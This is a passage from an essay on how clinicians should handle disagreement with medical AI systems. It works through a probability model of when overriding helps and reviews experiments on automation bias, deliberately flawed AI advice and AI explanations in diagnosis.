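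Overruling an AI also takes effort. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. To override the flag, the endocrinologist has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. Accepting the flag requires much less explanation, even though it could lead to unnecessary care.

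Dr. Parker could also call a colleague. *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) proposes a "rule of disagreement" for diagnostic AI. The physician may go ahead if the system confirms the diagnosis, but another physician must give a second opinion if the system contradicts it. Two physicians who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or both see that they need more evidence, but a physician cannot do this with the software.

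Kempt and Nagel compare the software to a colleague who gives a dissenting opinion and then dies before anyone can discuss it. They argue that the physician in charge may not adopt that opinion based on the colleague's track record, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. The comparison supports their point about responsibility better than their point about what to believe. If the colleague had been right far more often than the physician, it would be odd for the physician to learn of the opinion and remain just as confident as before.

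The rule gives up some of the time that AI could save and assumes that a second physician is available, drawbacks that Kempt and Nagel accept. Where there are no doctors at all, they think the need for some medical care outweighs their concerns about responsibility. They admit in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* that physicians could also get around the rule by looking at the system's answer first and shaping their own diagnosis to fit. They suggest software that responds only after the physician has proposed a diagnosis.

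This rule is hard to apply in the embolism case because treatment works only if it comes promptly. A second physician might also recommend a third treatment, such as a clot-dissolving drug, and Dr. Parker would then have three opinions to reconcile. These objections are weaker in screening, where a few days' delay usually matters less and the choice is often just whether to do more tests.

Pozzi and colleagues prefer to treat the disagreement as a sign that the case is uncertain and that Dr. Parker should reconsider before deciding. She might look for more evidence, repeat a test or change the dose. In their example, she settles on a short course of anticoagulant, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose. They argue that neither side's authority should settle the matter. Like Lange, they want clinicians to weigh the machine's output with everything else they know. They also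 think a standard protocol for all disagreements would be a mistake.

This is sensible advice, but it does not tell Dr. Parker how far to move. The short course is attractive partly because it falls between the two recommendations, but a disagreement does not show that the right answer is in the middle. If this patient needs no treatment, even a short course adds some risk of bleeding for no benefit. Other decisions have no middle option, such as whether the woman with the specks in her breast should have a biopsy now.

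*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a more exact way to combine the two opinions, called the "peer model". One version adds the clinician's and the algorithm's probabilities for each diagnosis, then rescales the totals to sum to 100%. If a doctor thinks disease A is 80% likely and disease B 20%, and the algorithm puts them at 30% and 70%, the combined figures are 55% and 45%. This gives both sides equal weight regardless of their track records, so it is suitable only if they are about equally good at diagnosis.

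No independent reply to the 2026 paper seems to have appeared yet. The closest is *Computer Says*, an editorial in the same journal by Starke, Drogt and Jongsma, but Jongsma also co-wrote the paper. *Computer Says* recommends treating disagreement as a "signal of uncertainty rather than error". It also suggests that systems display their uncertainty and warn users when a decision depends on something only the patient can report. PE-TER, for example, could warn users that its recommendation ignores how the patient feels about bleeding.

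### What the two sides disagree about

The best response depends on why the clinician and the system differ. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, use three breast cancer cases to separate real disagreements from errors. In the first, which they call a mistake, the physician writes down the wrong treatment history and plans a first treatment, while the system correctly refers to earlier ones. In the second, which they call a malfunction, the system misreads the images and reports late-stage cancer in a patient who has no complaints. In both cases the hospital should go with whichever side made no error. The third case is the only real disagreement. The physician finds no cancer and the system diagnoses an early one, but the physician can see how the system might have reached that result.

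Conflicts are easier to sort this way afterwards than at the time, but Dr. Parker can quickly check whether she has read the patient's file correctly and whether PE-TER received the right scan. Kempt and colleagues worry that physicians who skip this step may feel they have to justify themselves against a system that has malfunctioned.

If there is no such error, Dr. Parker and PE-TER may be using different evidence. PE-TER might base its recommendation mainly on the scan, while Dr. Parker has also examined and listened to the patient. She can try to find out what information PE-TER received and add what is missing.

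The clinician and the machine may also have the same evidence and weigh it differently. Suppose PE-TER's data include the earlier bleeding. Pozzi and colleagues ask how much the bleeding should count, and whether anyone can say how serious it is without considering what the patient would gain from treatment. More information about this patient may not help resolve the disagreement, though outcomes from similar patients might. Pozzi and colleagues think some disagreement of this kind is inevitable, because medicine has no objective baseline for how much risk is acceptable.

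Finally, the conflict may be about values. Both recommendations are cautious, but PE-TER's is meant to prevent harm from the clot and Dr. Parker's is meant to prevent a serious bleed. Even perfect predictions would not determine which danger should matter more to this patient.

Whether a patient can help settle a disagreement depends on whether it concerns the evidence or the patient's values. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that patients cannot reasonably arbitrate between "rival epistemic authorities" when they are unable to assess either. That is a good objection to asking the embolism patient whether the scan or Dr. Parker's examination is the better guide. It does not apply to asking how much the patient fears another bleed, which the patient knows better than anyone. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, leave open whether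 clinicians should tell patients about these disagreements. When values are at stake, the case for telling them is strong, because otherwise Dr. Parker and PE-TER's developers will decide for the patient.

#### Overlooking a finding and interpreting it differently

For a clinician, overlooking an abnormality is different from seeing it and thinking it unimportant. *AI Persuasion, Bayesian Attribution, and Career Concerns of Doctors* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds a mathematical model around this distinction. In the model, abnormalities can appear in either of two tests, but only one test reveals whether the patient has the disease. The doctor and the AI can each miss an abnormality or be wrong about which test matters.

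Suppose the doctor says there is no disease and the AI says there is. If the AI shows her an abnormality she missed in the test she relies on, she has a strong reason to change her mind, because the basic model assumes that neither side sees abnormalities that are not there. If both saw the same abnormalities and disagree only about which test matters, a doctor who is good at interpretation will keep her own view.

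Li and colleagues then show that the AI can be more persuasive if it gives only its diagnosis, without the findings behind it. The doctor cannot tell whether she missed something or the AI is interpreting the same findings differently, so she weighs both possibilities. The chance that she missed something may lead her to follow the AI even when she would have resisted had she known why they really disagreed. The effect is strongest for doctors who often overlook abnormalities.

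In their model, hiding the findings can also make diagnoses more accurate when less skilled doctors would otherwise ignore the AI to protect their reputations. But it does so by removing the information a doctor would need to contest the output. The result is theoretical and assumes that doctors calculate probabilities correctly. Most of the radiologists Lebovitz and colleagues observed handled unexplained results less carefully than that.

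Dr. Parker has already seen the clot that PE-TER detected, so highlighting it again would be pointless. If PE-TER had marked a second clot that she had missed, she could perhaps settle the matter in a minute by looking at the scan. Similarly, the box on the mammogram can help a radiologist who missed the specks, but it gives no new reason to reconsider to one who noticed them and judged them harmless.

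### A model of when overriding helps

How good does a clinician's judgement have to be before overriding a better system does more good than harm? The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. It concerns a yes-or-no diagnosis, which the AI gets right 90% of the time and the clinician 75%. All errors are equally harmful. The two sides' errors are independent, so the clinician is no more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong than when it is right. On average, 1,000 patients will divide up like this:

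| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 675 | 225 | 900 |
| AI wrong | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

The clinician and the AI disagree about 300 patients. The AI is right in 225 of these cases and the clinician is right in the other 75. The AI also makes 25 errors that cause no disagreement, because the clinician is wrong about those patients too and a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.

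Suppose the hospital follows the AI unless someone reviews a disagreement and reverses the output. Among these 300 patients, let *h* be the share of the AI's errors that the review reverses, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the review reverses. The review corrects 75*h* diagnoses and spoils 225*f*. It therefore helps only if

75*h* > 225*f*, or *h* > 3*f*.

A reviewer who catches 60% of the AI's errors but also reverses 20% of its correct outputs produces no net gain, because 45 patients gain a correct diagnosis and 45 lose one. If the reviewer reverses only 8% of the correct outputs, 18 patients lose a correct diagnosis and there are 27 more correct diagnoses overall.

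The bar rises quickly as the AI improves. If it is right 97% of the time and the clinician still 75%, it will be right in 242.5 disagreements on average and wrong in 22.5. *h* must now be about 10.8 times *f*. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors can afford to reverse only about 5.6% of the correct outputs. In general, if the AI's accuracy is *a*, the clinician's is *c* and their errors are independent, the factor is

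[*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)] ÷ [*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)].

This factor is the AI's odds of being right divided by the clinician's, so it is lower for more accurate clinicians. If the clinician is right 85% of the time, the factor for the 90% system falls from 3 to about 1.6. If clinician and AI are equally accurate, as in the embolism case, the factor is 1, and a review helps if it is even slightly more likely to reverse wrong outputs than right ones.

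The same arithmetic can test Kempt and Nagel's rule. Suppose a second physician, also right 75% of the time and making independent errors, settles each disagreement. In disagreements where the AI is wrong, the second physician sides with the first 75% of the time, which corrects about 56 diagnoses. In disagreements where the AI is right, the second physician sides with the first 25% of the time, which replaces about 56 correct diagnoses with wrong ones. The hospital ends up with 900 correct diagnoses, more than the 750 the first physician would make alone but the same number it would get by always following the AI. With the 97% system, second opinions would lower the number from 970 to about 926.

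This model treats the second physician as a tiebreaker who never talks to the first, so it leaves out the exchange of reasons that Kempt and Nagel consider most important. Two physicians who discuss a case may notice a finding that one of them missed, and so do better than the modeled vote. A good additional test could help even more. If a test that is right 95% of the time settled all 300 disagreements, the total would rise from 900 to 960.

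The model also gives some support to treating disagreement as information, because the AI is wrong more often when the other judge disagrees, as in the earlier tumour scan example. A hospital that can run only 300 extra tests should use them on cases where the two disagree, but if no further evidence is available, it should still follow the AI.

### When clinician and AI are wrong together

Rules for disagreement do not help patients when the clinician and the AI agree on a wrong diagnosis. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this false confirmation, according to Pozzi and colleagues. It is a serious problem for contesting decisions because the clinician becomes more confident in the wrong diagnosis and has no reason to challenge it.

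Under Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, physicians must justify themselves when the AI contradicts them but may proceed when it agrees. In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) object that two judges can reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence. A physician therefore has to explain why the AI's output counts as confirmation, which is difficult when the system is opaque. They argue that if disagreement requires a second physician, agreement does too. The hospital would then need a second physician for every case, and AI would make diagnosis slower.

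In the model, agreement is much safer than disagreement, but 25 of the 700 agreements are still wrong. If a second physician who is right 75% of the time reviewed all 700, they would object to about 19 of the wrong diagnoses and about 169 of the 675 correct ones. The review would take a lot of work, and most of the objections would be mistaken. Kempt and Nagel therefore have a good reason to focus on disagreements, although Jongsma and Sand are right that agreement does not show that a diagnosis is correct.

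Their objection is stronger if the clinician and the AI tend to err on the same patients. This may happen, for example, when the AI has learned from clinicians' diagnoses or when a blurred scan misleads both.

Suppose the AI is still right 90% of the time and the clinician 75%, but they now disagree about only 200 patients. The AI must still be right about 150 more patients than the clinician overall, so the disagreements split 175 to 25:

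| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 300 | 200 |
| AI right, clinician wrong | 225 | 175 |
| Clinician right, AI wrong | 75 | 25 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 75 |
| *h* must exceed *f* by a factor of | 3 | 7 |

Neither side has become less accurate, but overriding is now much harder to justify, and three times as many patients have a wrong diagnosis that nobody disputes. Even a reviewer who settled every disagreement correctly would reach only 925 correct diagnoses, compared with 975 when errors are independent. The hospital would have to check some of the cases in which clinician and AI agreed to find out whether a one-third fall in disagreements is good news, as a manager might easily assume.

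### When one error is worse than another

So far the model has treated all errors as equally harmful, which is rarely true in medicine. Pozzi and Jongsma describe a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from the heart or the gut. The AI reports a high probability of a cardiac event and advises immediate admission. The physician suspects the gut and would arrange a later appointment. If the physician wrongly overrides the AI, the patient may have a heart attack at home, whereas wrongly following it means an unnecessary hospital stay.

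Let *r* be the harm of reversing a correct output divided by the harm of leaving a wrong one in place. With the original accuracies and independent errors, a review helps only if *h* is more than 3*r* times *f*. If sending a heart patient home is 10 times as bad as an unneeded admission, overruling the AI's advice to admit makes sense only if *h* is more than 30 times *f*.

The opposite happens if the AI would send the patient home and the physician suspects a heart attack. Now *r* is one tenth, and the review helps if *h* is more than 0.3 times *f*. Even a reviewer who reversed half of these outputs at random would do more good than harm, because each heart attack caught would make up for 10 unneeded admissions. A hospital could therefore reasonably make it easy for clinicians to override an all-clear and hard to override an alarm.

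These figures assume that the AI is right in three out of four disagreements whichever way it answers, which would be true if half of the patients had the condition and the AI and the clinician were each as good at recognising sick people as healthy ones. For rarer conditions, how often the AI is right depends heavily on which answer it gives. If only 10% of patients have the condition, an AI alarm that the clinician doubts is right only a quarter of the time, while an all-clear that the clinician doubts is right about 96% of the time. Overruling an alarm then helps if *h* is more than a third of *f*, provided the harms are equal. If a missed case is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, *h* must be more than about 3.3 times *f*. A clinician therefore can't decide when to override the AI from an overall accuracy figure alone.

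In the embolism case, as in the biopsy decision, *r* depends partly on the patient. Someone who almost died from an earlier bleed may reasonably consider another bleed as bad as a dangerous clot. That could give Dr. Parker good reason to override PE-TER even if its probabilities are accurate.

### Broken legs

A reviewer who has relevant information that the machine lacks could be much more likely to reverse its wrong outputs than its right ones. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave a well-known example in the 1950s. Suppose a statistical formula predicts with 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you learn that the professor has just broken a leg. You would be right to ignore the formula, even if it usually predicts better than you do, because it doesn't take the broken leg into account.

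In a broken-leg case, the person only needs a relevant fact that the system lacks, and need not be better at weighing evidence. Suppose the clinician in the model knows such facts about 40 of the 300 patients in dispute, and the AI is wrong about 30 of the 40. If she overrides it only for those 40 patients, she corrects 30 diagnoses and introduces 10 errors. This makes *h* 40% and *f* about 4%, a ratio of 9 to 1, and the number of correct diagnoses rises from 900 to 920. If she overrode the AI for 40 of the 300 patients at random, she would correct about 10 diagnoses and introduce about 30 errors.

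The fact can also concern a whole group of patients. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* points out that a model "errs by whole classes of patients", and that it is certified for a population while a clinician decides for one person. Suppose half of the AI's 100 errors fall among 100 patients of a kind its developers never tested it on, so that it is right about only 50 of them. A clinician who is right about 75 of them should follow her own judgement for that group and the AI's for everyone else, which would give 925 correct diagnoses in all. She does not need to know why the AI fails with these patients, as long as she knows that it does and can recognise them.

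Clinicians can easily mistake a fact the model has already used for a broken leg. Dr. Parker notices that her patient is stable, but PE-TER has already compared the patient with other stable people, so she would be counting the same fact twice. The history of bleeding may be in PE-TER's data too. She would have a real broken leg if the patient told her about a severe reaction to an anticoagulant at another hospital and the reaction wasn't in the record. The patient's fear of bleeding may not change the probability of a bleed, but it does change how much a bleed matters, so it can justify an override even when PE-TER's predictions are correct.

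Before relying on such a fact, Dr. Parker should ask whether PE-TER already had it and whether it would change the probable outcome or the patient's preferences. If the system accepts new information, she can enter the fact and see whether the recommendation changes. Kempt and Nagel warn against adjusting a system's settings until it gives the answer the physician expected. Entering a fact is different because the fact is true or false regardless of what she would like PE-TER to recommend, and a colleague can check it.

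Patients will often be the first to know about a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the AI lacks. The woman with the missing biopsy record knows such a fact, and so does an embolism patient who remembers the bad reaction. Neither has to outperform the AI, but both depend on a clinician who will recognise that the fact matters and act on it. Experiments can measure how often clinicians reverse wrong recommendations and how often they mistakenly reverse correct ones.

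## Experiments: do clinicians catch wrong recommendations?

The more accurate an AI system is than the people who use it, the more selective they must be about overriding it. By 2026, AI scored well above doctors on many tests that used written cases. Brothers Judd Blog's *ABOVE AVERAGE IS OVER* (2026) carries a news report about Mira, a system that researchers in Germany built to order tests, prescribe drugs and admit patients within a simulated medical record. Mira correctly diagnosed about 87% of more than 500 emergency cases, compared with 78% for a panel of six doctors. The gap can be much wider on hard cases. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of the 302 cases they reviewed.

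### Doctors, AI and the two together

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion piece in the medical journal JAMA, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors, with or without AI, in tasks such as diagnosing, choosing tests and prescribing. They think a doctor who stays involved to correct the AI's errors will probably make its performance worse. If they are right, giving doctors the power to override such a system harms patients on average.

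Medical Economics describes the main evidence for this claim, a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. People and AI did better together when the people outperformed the AI, but adding a person lowered the AI's performance when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies similarly found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than medical AI alone. Emanuel and colleagues blame this partly on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate than oneself.

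These results fit the override model, in which a reviewer who is not selective enough spoils more diagnoses than she corrects. But an average over many experiments does not show whether a doctor would also do harm if she overrode the AI only when she knew a relevant fact that it lacked.

Goldman's advice to look at an expert's interests applies to this piece. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* points out that one co-author, Neal Khosla, runs an AI primary care company, and that his father and fellow co-author, Vinod Khosla, has invested in that company and in OpenAI. Emanuel is a partner at an investment firm with health care holdings. These interests do not make the evidence wrong, but they are a reason to examine it closely.

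TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports that John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objected that many of the studies were simulations and not blinded experiments, and that some did not support the conclusion. Emanuel replied that ChatGPT was less than four years old and that the prediction concerned the next four years. This fairly answers doubts about how good AI will become, but it doesn't address whether simulated cases measure the right thing. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations.

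Someone has to question and examine a patient before there is a written case to diagnose, and deciding what to ask is part of diagnosis. Researchers at Mass General Brigham tested 21 language models and found that they still did poorly at listing possible diagnoses when information was missing (*AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*). Seampoint's *The AI-Beats-Doctors Study Didn't Measure ER Medicine* similarly criticizes a widely reported 2026 study in the journal Science, whose emergency-room experiment used text records of 76 past patients. Two senior physicians read the same kind of records at their desks.

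The objection is weaker for mammograms, because the software analyses the same kind of image in a test as in a clinic. The German and Swedish screening results also came from real patients, as did those of a 2023 randomised trial that Emanuel and colleagues cite. In that trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

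Whyte also said that medicine "is not a collection of tasks", which may be a good reason to keep doctors. But a patient who contests a diagnosis is contesting the result of one task, and wants to know whether the doctor's involvement makes it more reliable.

Experiments with language models have had mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 physicians work through written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. But in a later Stanford-led study of how to manage complicated patients, doctors who used a chatbot performed as well as the chatbot alone, according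 to *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* (The Brighter Side of News).

Clinicians can reject good advice or accept bad advice, and a team's average score combines both kinds of failure. To measure how often clinicians accept bad advice, researchers deliberately give them wrong advice.

### Wrong advice on purpose

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

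Physicians given error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages probably understate the effect of the flawed advice, because they include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the second group was right in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* also reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the AI. The physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, while German radiologists typically spent 99 seconds on an examination with an alert, so haste is not an obvious explanation for the physicians' errors.

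The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none. It also had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether training reduced the effect of flawed advice, though training clearly did not eliminate it.

Other experiments suggest that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study in which incorrect AI recommendations made healthcare professionals significantly less accurate than their baseline. An influential early study by Jabbour and colleagues, published in JAMA in 2023, found that the accuracy of 457 clinicians fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a biased AI model. Marked-up images explaining the predictions did little to restore their accuracy.

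Experience offers some protection against wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

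Trainees showed a similar pattern in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment on breast imaging. They chose the right next step in 84.0% of assessments with correct AI advice and 67.3% with wrong advice. Accuracy fell significantly among those early in their training but was stable among advanced trainees. So if a doctor checks the software's rating for the woman with the specks in her breast, the doctor's level of training matters.

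Clinicians do worst when the advice is designed to mislead them. Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors*, summarises a 2026 experiment in which 225 physicians received AI advice on written cases of severe brain illness. When the researchers steered the advice towards a harmful choice, physicians made that kind of choice in 49.4% of the targeted decisions, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Physicians avoided harm in the other half of the targeted decisions, but only two of them detected the manipulation, so the rest could reject one bad recommendation and still trust the next.

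### Learning that a system is wrong

A clinician who uses a system every day might still learn from her patients' outcomes that it makes mistakes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the rest as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The drug actually worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups, so the labels were meaningless.

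In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "highly sensitive" label and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, averaging 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. If the patients had been real, many in the second group would have gone without a drug that worked.

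In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent of patients recovered whether or not they received it. Physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 47.2 for the rest, when the correct answer was zero.

Following the labels partly hid the evidence that they were wrong. In the second experiment, the typical physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, saw most of them recover, and had only about seven untreated patients to compare them with. A doctor who follows a system's advice rarely sees what would have happened otherwise. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the typical physician treated about 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, which is a reasonable comparison, and still concluded that the drug worked moderately well.

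The physicians' trust in the labels was easier to defend than their trust in the drug. Vinas and colleagues did not say whether anyone had validated the AI, and they think participants probably assumed that someone had. A doctor who believes a system was tested on thousands of patients shouldn't abandon it after 60. But the instructions said the drug's effectiveness was unproven, so the physicians could not justify their trust in it the same way.

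The physicians could also use almost nothing they knew about medicine, because the disease was fictional, the patients had no histories, and the only choices were to treat or not to treat. The experiment tested how well physicians learn from outcomes, which may have little to do with how well they recognise a wrong diagnosis of a disease they know. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, who were not told that the labels came from an AI. The problem may therefore arise with any labels, not only those from an AI.

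Physicians' stated trust in AI made no significant difference to how often they gave the drug. A hospital therefore can't assume that physicians who say they distrust AI are more likely to notice a faulty system.

### When physicians improved on bad advice

Clinicians did much better in an experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treating sepsis often have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI model that finds similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them.

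The researchers first tested the model on the records of 6,928 patients it had not seen in training. Overall, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the original clinicians' decisions, but this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. A hospital that knew only the overall result would wrongly expect the model to help most where doctors most want help.

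Sivaraman and colleagues then gave 228 US critical care physicians four to six complex cases each, with 14 to 16 possible treatments per case. Five sepsis specialists had rated every treatment beforehand without seeing the AI's advice. Physicians working without AI chose a top-rated treatment in 47.1% of decisions. Physicians who saw the AI's single recommendation did so in 56.3%, even though always following that recommendation would have led to a top-rated treatment in only 31.8%.

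The improvement from 47.1% to 56.3% could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that bad advice helped. It does show that physicians could do far better than the advice they received, which was usually not the best.

They did this mainly by adjusting the recommendation. The treatments formed a grid, with fluid doses along one side and vasopressor doses along the other. When the advice was poor, physicians chose a treatment one step away from the recommended one in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% when they had no AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the advice was good, they chose a neighbouring treatment much less often than physicians without AI. A few wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and one felt that someone was watching and judging the decision.

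Physicians still showed some automation bias. They chose the exact treatment the AI recommended in 26.8% of decisions when they could see the recommendation, compared with 8.0% when they could not. This increase was not clearly larger when the advice was good.

These physicians may have done better than those in Pakistan for two reasons. The written cases included physical examinations and scans from the patients' notes, while the model used only vital signs, test results and other structured data, so the physicians had information that the model lacked, as in Meehl's example of the broken leg. Unlike a radiologist who must accept or reject an alert, they could also move part of the way towards the advice, as Dr. Parker does when she settles on a short course of anticoagulant.

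The result also depends on the cases the researchers chose. There were only six, all complex, and neighbouring treatments worked well partly because the best treatments happened to be close to the AI's poor recommendations. A small adjustment would not be enough in a case where the AI is completely wrong.

Making the AI less directive did not lead physicians to think more independently, contrary to what Sivaraman and colleagues expected. Physicians who saw two or three options to consider chose a top-rated treatment 47.9% of the time, and those who saw only options to avoid did so 42.9% of the time. When the AI wrongly warned against a good treatment, physicians tended to avoid it. Some of those who saw several options complained that the options conflicted and that the AI seemed equally confident in each, whereas a single clear recommendation gave physicians something definite to disagree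 with.

### Why an explanation must be checkable

Many ethicists hope that explanations will help clinicians notice errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether they do with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the other three received advice from the language model GPT-4 in different formats. The researchers did not remove GPT-4's mistakes.

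| Format of the advice | AI's first answer correct | Radiologists followed it when right | Radiologists followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges reflect whether the AI's explanation was itself correct.)

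Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI. The gains from the other two formats were small enough to be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors.

The figures in the table support that conclusion only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time when they saw detailed reasoning, and about as often when they saw almost none. They also followed 94% of the correct diagnoses that came with an incorrect explanation. They may have recognised the right diagnosis themselves, or they may not have checked the reasoning closely.

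Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses more accurate. The benefit remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. It disappeared when they looked only at cases in which the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, though this also removed the cases where the format could matter most. The AI was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, so the figures for wrong advice depend heavily on a few patients.

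Spitzer and colleagues also report that the AI alone outperformed every group of radiologists, even though those with step-by-step reasoning rejected about 70% of its wrong diagnoses and fewer than 10% of its right ones. If the questions had been yes-or-no, those rates would have raised accuracy from the AI's 80% to at least 86%. But when many diagnoses are possible, a radiologist who rejects a wrong one still has to find the right one. Many of these radiologists must have correctly rejected the AI's diagnosis and then given a different wrong one.

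Other experiments have found that explanations can make decisions less accurate. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations improved the students' accuracy when the algorithm was right and reduced it when the algorithm was wrong, as one would expect if explanations simply make advice more persuasive.

An explanation can be persuasive without helping the reader judge whether a diagnosis is right. Suppose an AI's diagnoses are right 80% of the time, and its explanations sound convincing 90% of the time whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. A diagnosis with a convincing explanation still has an 80% chance of being right. Now suppose each explanation cites a finding that the reader can look up, and the finding turns out to be absent in 60% of the wrong cases and 5% of the right ones. Among 100 patients, the finding will be absent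 for 12 with a wrong diagnosis and 4 with a right one. A diagnosis is therefore wrong 75% of the time when the cited finding is absent, and right about 90% of the time when it is present.

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a scenario in which a doctor could check an explanation this way. A patient with a blood clot in the lung gets worse, and the medical team suspects the drug isn't working. The AI instead points to a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. A doctor can look for lupus in the patient's record and then test for heart inflammation, without knowing how the AI reached the idea.

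Even a long written explanation may contain little that a reader can check. One of Spitzer and colleagues' cases was a 59-year-old woman with a painful eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and many more in the liver, and GPT-4 correctly diagnosed a melanoma that had spread from the eye. A radiologist can confirm the masses from the scans. But a step in the explanation called "Pathological Confirmation" said only that surgeons had removed the eye partly to obtain tissue. The case description gave no result from that tissue, so the step did not confirm the diagnosis. The same heading could make a wrong diagnosis look equally secure.

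Checking the facts in an explanation will show when an AI has misread a scan, but not necessarily when it has drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct reading or left out a fact that supports a different conclusion. Catching those errors takes enough knowledge to judge the inference, and most patients don't have it.

Heat maps, which Holm criticised for not showing why an area mattered, are even harder to use as a check. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it only to 88.5%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

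When clinicians see the AI's answer also affects whether they check it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of skin disease in which physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. This supports Kempt and Nagel's suggestion that software should respond only after the physician has proposed a diagnosis. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved accuracy significantly and late ones barely helped. Both findings make sense if early advice has more influence. A hospital that delays the AI's answer may catch more of its errors but lose some of the benefit when the AI is right.

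### What written cases leave out

Most of these experiments used short written cases, called vignettes. Vignettes let researchers show many clinicians the same error and know the right answer, but they can misrepresent clinical practice in several ways.

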